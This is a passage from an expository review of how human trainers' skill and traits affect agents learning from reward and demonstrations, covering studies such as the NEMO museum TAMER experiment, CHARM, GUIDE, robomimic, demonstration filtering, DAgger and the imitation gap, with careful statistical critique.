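A far larger experiment, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), used TAMER at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. There, 352 children and 209 adults, aged 6 to 72, each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. The agent earned 100 points for finishing a level and one for each coin collected or monster killed, and lost ten for dying. Some visitors also saw how their relatives' or friends' agents were doing. Some were told that the agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as their key presses, though it learned only from the key presses.

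Both adults and children managed to teach the agent to play, but none of the published reports directly compares the two groups' agents. The clearest result about age comes from *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), which found that the instruction to use facial expressions made agents trained by female visitors worse, especially if the trainer was under 13 (p = 0.008). The researchers had expected the instruction to distract people from giving good feedback with the keys.

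This result is tentative. In the 2015 report, visitors who heard the instruction trained worse agents overall, but the differences were tiny and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.28). When researchers divide people by sex and age, an effect may appear only because there are many ways to divide them. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) also sorts trainers by the highest level their agent usually reached before comparing the agents' scores. This groups trainers by the outcome being studied, which makes the comparisons hard to interpret.

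The 2020 paper excluded 63 of the 561 visitors. Three had never played Super Mario Bros and could not judge how Mario was doing. Most of the others misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or got stuck and alternated between reward and punishment at random. These exclusions removed the people with the least task expertise and many of the worst teachers. The scores of the agents trained by the remaining visitors still formed three separate clusters, one for each level of the game.

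A low score did not always mean bad teaching. Agents' scores rose quickly at first, because running to the right is easy to teach and finishes the level, but many later fell. The researchers observed that trainers had moved on to more complicated behavior, such as picking up mushrooms, which added nothing to the score and required Mario to stop or turn back. An agent that learned this behavior would score lower than one that had only been taught to run right.

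One comparison in the study hints that knowing the learning algorithm helps trainers. Before the experiment, the lead researcher trained ten agents on the first level, and they averaged 120 points after 12 attempts. The visitors' agents averaged less than 60 in every condition, although they could also earn points on two further levels. The researcher knew the algorithm, but also knew the game's scoring, had no children to supervise and did not have to stop after 15 minutes. With results from only one such trainer, we can't tell how much each advantage contributed.

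### Do a trainer's traits predict accurate ratings?

The CHARM study by Fang and colleagues measured technical experience directly, but it examined how accurate people's ratings were and did not train agents on them. In the atrium of a university building, 46 passers-by answered 28 questions about their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and personality. They then watched a simulated robot fit nuts onto pegs and prepare coffee. The robot paused every 30 actions, and participants had five seconds to choose one of five faces, from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied."

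The researchers compared participants' ratings with a reward function fitted to expert demonstrations. They counted a rating as accurate if it and the reward were both positive, both neutral or both negative. Average accuracy was 51.79%, and the best participant reached 74.50%. Choosing among the three categories at random would give 33%. Some mismatches may reflect disagreement rather than error, since a person can reasonably dislike a movement that resembles the demonstrations.

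Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with robot experience, 0.16 with education, and less with teaching experience, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fang and colleagues consider any correlation above 0.1 notable, because even the reward correlated at only 0.563 with people's ratings. But the 0.563 comes from thousands of ratings, while the correlations with traits come from 46 people. In a sample that small, a trait unrelated to accuracy would show a correlation stronger than 0.1, positive or negative, about half the time.

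The paper gives no p-values for these correlations, but they can be calculated with standard formulas. For robot experience, p is about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.50. For education, p is about 0.29, and the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.43. Both results are consistent with anything from no correlation to a substantial benefit. A study would need about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25. Even if the estimate for robot experience is exactly right, such experience accounts for only 6% of the variation in accuracy.

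Fang and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict each rating, with and without the questionnaire answers.

| Information given to the network | Accuracy, five-point ratings | Accuracy, positive or negative only |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 20% | 50% |
| Reward | 32.59% | 79.35% |
| Reward and questionnaire answers | 55.83% | 87.03% |

The improvement may not show that traits shape feedback, because the network was tested on people whose ratings it had also trained on. The researchers pooled all 4,655 ratings and randomly set aside 10% for testing. Each participant gave about 100 ratings, so the network typically trained on about 90 of a person's ratings and had to predict the other ten. Hardly any two people would have given the same 28 questionnaire answers, so the network could have used the answers to identify each person and learned how often that person clicks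 "Satisfied," without learning how robot experience affects ratings. Participant ID numbers might have improved its predictions just as much.

A fair test would evaluate a model on people whose data it was not trained on. Li and colleagues did this with the museum videos when they trained a network to predict from a visitor's face whether a key press was positive or negative. Its accuracy on new visitors was between 66% and 78%, depending on the condition. CHARM shows that people differ consistently in how they rate, but not that a questionnaire can predict how a new trainer will rate.

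### Cognitive tests and newer agents

More recent experiments compare trainers by mental skills instead of technical background. They use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to act, here directly from images of a game. The largest, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Participants first took six short tests, including reacting to a change of color, predicting where a moving ball would go and mentally rotating shapes. They then trained agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze and chase an opponent through one. They rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse, and the agent learned from both these ratings and the game's own reward.

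The 15 people with the highest test scores trained better agents than the average for all 50 trainers. Since that average includes those 15, their lead over the other 35 must be larger. Its exact size is unclear because the paper reports a correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and agent performance (p = 0.001), and a correlation cannot exceed 1. In both maze games, the average agent across all 50 trainers still far outperformed the same learning algorithm without a trainer, so high scores were not essential.

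*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) reports similar results from 50 people who took the same tests and used a neural-network version of TAMER. People who scored higher at rotating shapes, fitting them together and predicting the ball's movement tended to train better treasure-hunting agents, and those with faster reactions tended to train better chasers. Bowling showed no significant relationship with any test. The researchers compared five test scores and an overall score with results from three games and a total, which makes 24 correlations, so about one would look significant by chance. They also removed outliers first and draw no general conclusion. The two papers come from the same laboratory and do not state whether the same people took part in both, so they may not be independent evidence.

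The link with reaction time may partly come from the algorithms. GUIDE matched every rating to what the agent had been doing two seconds earlier in bowling and one second earlier in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays after trying the system themselves. If a participant took two seconds to judge a move in a maze, GUIDE would apply the rating to whatever the agent did one second after that move. A slower trainer with equally good judgment could therefore produce a worse agent.

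How much these differences matter also depends on how the agent learns from the ratings. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers, so it is not a separate replication. It turned each trainer's ratings into comparisons between moments at most five seconds apart and fitted a reward model to them. The agent then kept learning from this model after the trainer had left. With the 15 top scorers, this worked better than GUIDE's original method in all three games. Across all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than the original in the treasure hunt, which suggests that the new method depended more on good ratings. When the reward models of all 50 trainers voted on each comparison, the top scorers' advantage nearly disappeared.

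## Do more skilled demonstrators produce better imitators?

A demonstrator has to perform the task, often through awkward controls, while other trainers may only rate the agent. The agent then learns from whatever the demonstrator managed to do. Experienced demonstrators produce better imitators than beginners in most experiments that compare them, although a more skilled performer can occasionally teach worse. How much difference experience makes depends heavily on the learning method, and recent studies disagree about whether discarding weaker demonstrations helps.

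### How novice demonstrations differ

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) compared six novices with four experts, who had done research on robot imitation learning or had operated robots in competitions. Each person tried 100 times to put a mug in a box, using the same display and a simulated robot hand that copied the movements of their own hand. Novices succeeded in 53% of trials and experts in 90%. Novices also moved the robot's wrist farther (2.01 meters per trial, compared with 1.55), turned it through a larger total angle (about 250 degrees, compared with 160), and moved less consistently from one trial to the next.

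Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) report in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* that lay users' demonstrations also contain abrupt corrections, oscillations, long pauses and repeated trial and error. Some of these flaws may reflect the users' standards as well as their ability. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* that a novice may be content with a slow or jerky run that completes the task.

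Inconsistent movements harm behavioral cloning by giving the learner conflicting actions for the same situation. Suppose half the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. A common form of cloning picks the sideways position a with the smallest squared error, here (a + 10)² + (a − 10)² = 2a² + 200. The minimum is at a = 0, which takes the robot straight into the obstacle. Two skilled people can also disagree in this way, but a novice's jitter adds conflicts even within one person's demonstrations.

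Pauses are harmful because the right action then depends on what came before. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several learners on recordings of a cheap robot arm putting a ball in a basket. Each recording began with an idle stretch before the operator moved, typically 2.8 seconds or about 84 video frames. The "correct" action in these frames was to stay still, yet they looked almost the same as the frame in which the arm set off. Diffusion Policy, a cloning method that generates a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, learned to stay still. Its arm failed to start in 106 of 110 tests. After Cowling cut the idle stretch from the recordings, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The same operator made all the recordings, so the pause, not a difference in skill, caused the failures. But ACT, another cloning method, started every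 time even when trained on the uncut recordings.

Cloning also copies errors as if the demonstrator had intended them. If a novice closes the gripper beside the mug, opens it and tries again, the learner treats closing on empty air as correct. The retry may still be useful, because it shows how to recover from a situation that careful demonstrations never reach. Discarding clumsy demonstrations can therefore remove useful examples of recovery along with the errors.

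### One experienced operator and six of mixed skill

The widely used robomimic demonstrations allow a direct comparison by skill. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people steer simulated robot arms over the internet with smartphones. For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. Six operators also recorded 50 each. The researchers labeled the two experienced operators "better," the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse."

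In the Square task, the robot must pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod. Demonstrations averaged 185 time steps for the better pair, 265 for the okay pair and 357 for the worse pair. The table shows how often three kinds of learner succeeded after training on different sets. Plain cloning chooses each action from the current situation alone. The learner with memory, BC-RNN, is a cloning method whose neural network carries information from one step to the next. BCQ is a form of offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed set of recordings without practicing the task itself.

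| Demonstrations | Number | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | Offline reinforcement learning (BCQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% | 22.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |

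With 100 demonstrations each, all three learners did best with the better pair of demonstrators and worst with the worse pair. Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's raised the success rate of cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3% but lowered that of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%.

If each time step counts equally in training, slow demonstrations have more influence than fast ones because they contain more steps. The worse pair supplies 357 of every 542 steps in the combined set, or 66%. Memory may help a learner handle slow demonstrations, because recent events can show whether the arm has just missed a grasp or is in the middle of a pause. Mandlekar and colleagues also had BC-RNN predict several possible actions with probabilities, which avoids averaging left and right into straight ahead. Without this feature, its success on the mixed-skill data fell substantially,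 so memory may not explain all of BC-RNN's advantage.

The combined set is also twice as large as the better pair's own set, so the gain of 7.3 points does not mean that novice demonstrations are as good as expert ones. Comparing sets of equal size is more informative. When trained on 200 demonstrations, the learner with memory reached 55.3% with the worse and okay pairs combined, 73.3% with the worse and better pairs combined, and 84.0% with the single experienced operator, the last under a stricter time limit of 400 steps instead of 500. But the single operator differs from the pairs in both skill and the consistency of one person's habits, and the experiment cannot separate the two. With only two people in each pair, some of the difference between pairs may also be personal style.

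The gap shrinks when the task is easy. On Can, in which the robot moves a soda can between bins, the learner with memory succeeded 92.0% of the time when trained on the worse pair's demonstrations and 99.3% when trained on the better pair's. Plain cloning still had a wide gap, with success rates of 56.7% and 83.3%.

Offline reinforcement learning uses a reward to estimate how good each action is, so in principle it can imitate the good parts of a recording and avoid the bad ones. On the Can task, using recordings of programs at different stages of training, the offline method BCQ had a success rate of 75.3%, compared with 64.7% for plain cloning. On the Square task, using demonstrations from all six people, BCQ's success rate was only 14.0%, compared with 52.7% for plain cloning and 78.0% for cloning with memory. CQL, another offline method, had a success rate of 0.7% on the same Square data.

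One possible reason is that the reward barely distinguishes clumsy demonstrations from neat ones. It depends only on completing the task, which every demonstrator eventually did, so the reward for a clumsy demonstration just comes later. But the methods also did poorly when the reward clearly separated good demonstrations from bad ones. An experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the right bin and one that threw it away. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%, while plain cloning, which ignores the reward, reached 64.0%. Cloning with memory does almost perfectly with about 100 good demonstrations of this task, but it reached only 70.0% with the bad ones mixed in.

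### People with different experience of robots

In robomimic, the learning method greatly changed how much skill mattered. *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (Rana, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found no sign of this with a different kind of learner. Its nine participants came from the computer science and engineering community at Georgia Tech. Three had never used a robot, three had worked with robots but never taught an arm, and three had taught robots by guiding an arm by hand. The groups differed in their knowledge of the learner and their practice with the equipment, but not in task expertise, since the tasks were things like closing a box lid and drawing an S.

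Each person guided the arm through 21 demonstrations. Rana and colleagues used these demonstrations to train four algorithms that learn the path of a movement, then ran each resulting model from four starting positions, for a total of 720 runs. Five online workers watched a video of each run and rated how much they agreed that the robot had completed the task efficiently and safely.

Average ratings rose significantly with the demonstrator's experience for all four algorithms combined (p = 0.039). In pairwise comparisons, only the least and most experienced groups differed significantly. Viewers also called the robot's movements inefficient more often when a person with little experience had taught it. There was no significant interaction between experience and algorithm (p = 0.95), so no algorithm appeared to benefit more than the others from experienced demonstrators.

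Rana and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of robots may matter more than practice at guiding a robot arm, because the top two groups differed little. The evidence is weak, since the middle group didn't differ significantly from the beginners either. Each level had only three people, and each person's demonstrations trained all four algorithms, which the analysis appears to ignore.

The procedure may also have hidden an interaction. Participants could repeat a demonstration until they were happy with it, and the researchers kept only the last attempt. The researchers then smoothed the recordings and, for some algorithms, stretched them to the same duration. These steps removed much of what makes novice data difficult, including failed attempts, jitter and uneven pace, before the algorithms were given the data.

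Yamaguchi and colleagues kept more of the natural variation in movement and held the amount of data constant. They trained two versions of Diffusion Policy on sets of 100 successful demonstrations, either from the novices or from the experts who had used the same display. One version took a 3D point cloud of the scene as input, and the other took only the positions of key points on the hand and mug. Within 400 time steps, the point-cloud version put the mug in the box about 48% of the time with novice data and 62% with expert data. The key-point version did so about 56% of the time with novice data and 70% with expert data.

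The gap of roughly 14 points remains after discarding every failed trial, so the robot also learned less from novices' successful demonstrations. The difference between typical novices and experts may be larger, because novices who succeeded more often supplied more of the demonstrations. Experts also need fewer attempts to produce 100 successes, about 111 compared with about 188 for novices. But there were only four experts, one of whom was the paper's first author.

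### Does filtering beat keeping everything?

Removing weak demonstrations before training can improve the imitator. Sojib and colleagues started with 300 demonstrations of each of two tasks, Can and Square, from 15 non-experts. They scored each demonstration automatically, dropped the lowest-scoring half and trained Diffusion Policy on the rest. Success rose from 31% to 86% on Can and from 44% to 79% on Square. The gains were smaller when the learner worked from camera images instead of exact object positions, with success rising from 5% to 21% on Can and from 21% to 34% on Square.

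They did not compare this with dropping a random half of the demonstrations. But fewer demonstrations alone are unlikely to explain such large gains, because another filter that kept half of the same Can data lowered success to 21%. On robomimic's Square task, where some demonstrators were experienced, their filter made little difference (87% success before and 90% after).

The score was meant to detect jerky motion. It treats the robot hand's position over time like a sound wave, splits it into slow and fast oscillations, and adds up the power of all of them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, showed that this sum does not measure jerkiness at all. By a standard identity (Parseval's), it equals

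W = T × Σ‖x(t)‖² = T² × (average of ‖x(t)‖²),

where T is the number of time steps and x(t) is the hand's position at step t. Putting the same positions in a random order would make the motion wildly jerky but leave W unchanged. Within a task the average barely varies, so a demonstration that takes twice as long has about four times the score. On Square, keeping the best-scoring half selects exactly the same 150 demonstrations as keeping the shortest half. The filter worked on lay users' data because their slowest demonstrations were the harmful ones, or at least came with the harmful habits.

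Xu and colleagues then compared ways of filtering robomimic's 300 mixed-skill demonstrations. The table gives Diffusion Policy's success rate on the Square task. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%.

| Demonstrations kept | 75 | 150 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Least jerky | not tested | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Highest estimated influence | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
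| Most varied paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Keeping the shortest or least jerky half of the demonstrations was significantly better than keeping a random half. No filter was significantly better than keeping everything, on this task or on Can. A useful gain is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for keeping the 225 demonstrations with the highest influence runs from 1.5 points below the full set to 6.1 points above it.

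The results with 75 demonstrations complicate the link between skill and usefulness. Sixty of the 75 shortest demonstrations came from the better pair and three from the worse pair, yet they were no more useful than a random 75. Demonstrations may be short because the nut started in a convenient place, so keeping only the shortest would leave out harder situations. The filter that favored varied paths kept 51 demonstrations from the worse pair and two from the better, and did very badly. But skill was not the only cause of such losses, since two other filters kept identical numbers from each skill level and one gave 47.0% while the other gave 58.0%.

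Some earlier reports are more favorable to heavy filtering. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports a 16% higher success rate on robomimic's Transport task, in which two arms pass a hammer between them, from training on only the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations. It argues that smoother demonstrations show more consistent actions in a given situation, which reduces the errors that compound during cloning. But when Xu and colleagues used the same smoothness measure to select 75 demonstrations on Square, the success rate was 63.3%, far below the result with all 300.

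Differences in scoring could explain some of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues first tested copies of each learner saved throughout training, with 50 test runs per copy, and reported the best result. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final copy from the same three training runs, with 200 test runs. The advantage disappeared, with success at 80.5% for all the data and 79.5% for the filtered set.

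The original robomimic results also give only the best score among many copies, which favors lucky scores. If 40 copies all had a true success rate of 70% and each had 50 independent test runs, the best would usually score above 80%. The learner with memory, trained on all 300 Square demonstrations, scored 76.0% by the first of Xu and colleagues' methods and 67.2% by the second. This inflation affects every row of the robomimic table, so the large differences by skill would probably remain without it. The gain from adding the worse pair to the better pair is less certain, because it is about as large as the variation between training runs.

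A filter can also correctly identify bad demonstrations and still produce a bad learner. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) tested seven quality measures on data in which 80% of the demonstrations had a deliberate defect. The measure that detected the defect best produced the worst-performing robot, while two mediocre detectors produced robots that performed within three percentage points of one trained with perfect filtering. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that measures based only on actions can detect small disturbances but miss structural errors in how the task is done.

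On robomimic, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the demonstrations people consider best do not necessarily produce the best robot. It favors influence scores, which estimate how much each demonstration contributed to a trained robot's successes and failures. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence and reports success rates up to 23.2% higher on robomimic, and 30.0% higher on real robots, than filters based on the recorded situations and actions. Outperforming other filters is easier than outperforming training on all the demonstrations. Influence scores can also be unstable. When Xu and colleagues calculated them from three separately trained learners, the rankings correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.31).

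How useful a demonstration is also depends on the input the learner receives. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave one group of novices a display that emphasized the robot's thumb and index finger. This group had the most successes of the three novice groups and the most consistent movements on four of five measures. Within 400 steps, robots trained on its demonstrations performed worst of the three groups when the learner received point clouds (46.3%) and best when it received key points (57.3%), so a score calculated from the demonstrations alone could not have predicted both results.

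### Large pretrained robot models

Training for many robots now starts with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers first train the model on a large dataset, often from many robots, and users then fine-tune it with a few demonstrations of their own task. A model that can already reach and grasp might be less affected by clumsy demonstrations.

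Sojib and colleagues tested this at a retirement facility. Five older adults, including people aged 79 to 86, practiced with the controls for 30 minutes and then each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of a robot opening a microwave. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5, a leading pretrained model, on each person's demonstrations and ran each copy 20 times. The average success rate was 15%. After the same filter removed 40% of each person's demonstrations, the average rose to 38%, and the success rate improved for all five people. The quality of the demonstrations therefore still mattered with a pretrained model.

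No expert taught the same model the same task, so it is unclear how much of the low success rate came from the teachers' inexperience. The fine-tuning method may also have contributed. Sojib and colleagues used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. In Cowling's experiments with π0.5, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 tests after fine-tuning with a version of LoRA, and in 130 of 200 after retraining the whole part that produces actions. The same operator gave the demonstrations in both cases. One test with a higher learning rate suggested that the model had learned too little with LoRA, so a poor result after fine-tuning does not always mean the demonstrations were poor.

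Cowling's results also suggest that pretraining alone does not protect a learner from pauses. π0.5 started moving in every test after training on the recordings that had made Diffusion Policy freeze. But SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model, failed to start in 94 of 200 tests, while ACT, which had no pretraining on robots, always started. Pretraining helped most clearly with very little data. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 tests and ACT in one, but with 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 and π0.5 in 30.

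Non-expert demonstrations can also be useful before fine-tuning. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 5,000 simulated demonstrations from crowdsourced operators, then fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks. Many of the crowd's demonstrations contained hesitations and detours. The researchers tried filtering this data, giving better parts more weight, and keeping all of it but adding a quality tag from 1 to 5 to each instruction. With tagging, the robot receives tag 5 when it performs a task. The table shows success rates with no crowd data, with ordinary cloning of all of it, and with the version of tagging that helped all three models.

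| Model | No crowd data | All crowd data, untagged | All crowd data, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.8% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.2% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

For π0.5 and X-VLA, including the imperfect data mattered far more than how the training handled its quality. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training, tagging beat untagged cloning in six of nine comparisons and tied in one. The best method also varied by model, since X-VLA did better with filtering than with tagging in every matched comparison. The researchers did not test an equally large set of expert demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how much the crowd's lack of skill hurt performance.

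On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9.6% of tests with fine-tuning alone, 31.7% after first training on 19,250 crowdsourced simulated demonstrations, and 32.5% when those demonstrations had quality tags. The older adults' demonstrations may have needed filtering more because there were so few of them. One bad demonstration is at least 5% of what one person recorded for the microwave, but it is a negligible part of 19,250, and later fine-tuning can correct what the model learned from it.

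## When is the most skilled performer not the best teacher?

In the robot experiments, experienced demonstrators usually produced better imitators. But experts may never get into the kind of trouble a learner does, or may rely on information the learner lacks. They may also work efficiently without making the purpose of their actions clear, or know little beyond one way of doing the task.

### Experts seldom show how to recover

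An agent trained by behavioral cloning learns only from situations the demonstrator reached. Suppose a driving agent trained this way makes a mistake in one of every thousand situations like those in its demonstrations. If it gets back on course after each mistake, it averages 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step drive and 0.2 in a 200-step drive. If instead its first mistake takes it somewhere no demonstration covers, and it then goes wrong at every remaining step, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes in this case, because a longer drive has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left after it.

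Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general bound on how much worse a clone can perform than its demonstrator. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the clone errs with probability ε in situations the demonstrator encounters, then over T steps its total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. Their remedy is DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner in situations the learner itself reaches. After each round of corrections, the learner retrains on all the data so far.

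With enough rounds, a learner trained with DAgger falls short of the expert by roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small, so the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, but beside a cliff u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for cloning.

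Ross and colleagues compared cloning with DAgger in a kart-racing game, using a human expert and a track the kart could fall off. Each round added about one lap of data. With cloning, extra laps by the expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The agent trained to imitate it often ended up pressed against an obstacle, and none of its demonstrations, however many it received, showed how to get free.

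Neither experiment included a weaker demonstrator, whose retries might have supplied some of the missing examples. The results therefore show that the expert's data had a gap, but not that a novice would have taught better. DAgger fills this gap with the expert still as the teacher.

Cloning errors also need not compound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the learner by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone's shortfall in reward need grow only in proportion to the length of the task, and need not grow at all if the total reward stays on a fixed scale. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their clones fell no further behind the expert as the episodes got longer.

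The proof assumes that the learner uses one rule for the whole task and that its model can represent the expert's policy exactly. The kart's learner could only add up weighted pixel values, so it probably could not represent a human driver's policy. Even a large neural network cannot represent the expert's policy exactly if the expert's decisions depend on something the network cannot observe.

### Experts can use what the learner lacks

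The imitation gap is the difference between what an expert does and what a learner with less information can learn by copying. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a puzzle about five doors. The first door has a combination lock and always gives a reward of 1. The other four are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other three each give a penalty of 2.

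An expert who knows where the prize is earns 2 every time. A learner without this information sees the expert open each of the four unlocked doors equally often, so it copies the expert by picking one at random. It earns an average of (2 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1. A demonstrator who does not know where the prize is and always enters the code earns 1, and so does a learner that copies this demonstrator.

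More data would not help the first learner. Weihs and colleagues proved that cloning produces the average of the expert's behavior over all the situations that look the same to the learner. In another of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor. Suppose the corridor extends ten cells each way from the start, and the learner can see one cell in each direction. An expert who knows where the goal is walks there in ten steps. The learner has seen the expert go left and right equally often, so it wanders at random and takes 91 steps on average. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal is not there would take 19 steps on average.

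Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and the student could see. Students were nearly optimal when both could see equally far, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. The largest differences did not always produce the worst students.

DAgger does not help when the expert acts on information hidden from the student, because the expert's corrections depend on that information too. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, trained programs as teachers, including one for a grid in which only the teacher knew which corner was the target. The teacher always succeeded, but its students succeeded 24% of the time with cloning and 38% with DAgger. When the researchers trained a teacher to use only information that the student could also observe, both always succeeded. In a separate test, students given the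 original teacher's full view matched it or came close, so missing information seems to explain the failures.

A teacher can even become more useful by performing worse. In a simulated robot task where students saw partly masked images, a teacher that scored 2,187 produced students that scored −268 with cloning. Mammadov and colleagues also tested an earlier method that penalizes the teacher, during its own training, for actions the student cannot copy. That teacher scored only 963, but its student scored 721. These results fit a simple equation:

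student's score = teacher's score − loss in copying.

A more skilled teacher helps only if the gain in the teacher's performance exceeds any increase in how far the learner falls short of it. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) describes the same trade-off for agents built on language models. An expert with more information that the learner can't see performs better but is harder for the learner to reproduce.

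These teachers were programs, but human demonstrators can have the same advantage. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a person who steers around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when nothing is in the way. A person may also rely on a sense of touch that the robot lacks. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that a robot without touch would first have to explore, which the expert never demonstrates because they don't need to do it.

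Precision can cause a similar problem. Suppose a skilled driver takes a bend 20 cm from the edge, and the learner's position varies around the driver's line with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The learner will go over the edge on about 16% of passes. A cautious driver who stays 60 cm away is slower, but a learner who copies that line with the same variation will go over on about 0.1% of passes.

### Doing a task and showing it

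Even when the learner can observe everything relevant, the fastest way to do a task may reveal little about it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people trying to teach it. The learner used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards someone is pursuing based on their behavior.

Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal, one over white tiles known to be safe and one over an orange tile that may be dangerous. A person knows whether the orange tile is safe and only wants to reach the goal. If it is safe, the person takes each route half the time. If it is dangerous, the person crosses it only 5% of the time, by mistake. An observer who initially thinks the tile is equally likely to be safe or dangerous will put the chance that it is safe at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, after seeing the person take the orange route, and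 at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%, after seeing the person take the white one.

Ho and colleagues model a teacher as someone who prefers the routes that make the observer's conclusion most accurate:

P(route) ∝ P(observer infers the truth from the route)^α.

If α is 0, the teacher picks a route at random. In the example, the teacher takes the orange route 72% of the time if α is 1 and 99% of the time if α is 5.

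They tested the model's predictions with 58 online participants on a grid with three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or took away two points, and participants knew which. One group only had to earn points. The other group was also told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would add to the participant's own bonus. The first group took efficient routes, while the second crossed more kinds of safe tile and revisited tiles far more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10).

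People who were trying to teach earned about as many points as those who were not, yet the learner inferred the true rewards more accurately from the people who were teaching. Scores alone would therefore not have identified the better teachers. The scores were similar partly because extra steps carried no penalty. If taking longer had reduced the score, the better teachers would have scored lower.

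All participants knew the rewards, and the groups differed in their instructions rather than their experience, so the difference in their demonstrations came from the intention to teach. An expert recorded during ordinary work may therefore teach less than the same expert would if asked to give a lesson. The benefit of teaching deliberately also depends on the learner. Inverse reinforcement learning can treat a detour over safe tiles as evidence about the tiles, whereas behavioral cloning would copy the detour.

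### A high average can hide uneven knowledge

A performer can score well by mastering one good route without learning what to do elsewhere, so a learner that leaves the route gets poor advice. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) tested this with artificial trainers in a simulated cleaning task. A robot had to wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way, using either a shorter or a longer sequence of actions. It gained 1 point for finishing, lost 1 for an irrecoverable mistake, and lost 0.01 for every other step.

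The researchers trained 100 agents without help and picked two as possible trainers. The specialist had nearly always taken the shorter path and had never encountered some situations on the longer one. The other agent, which they call a polymath, had practiced both paths about equally. During training, the specialist averaged 0.111 points per attempt and the polymath averaged −0.004.

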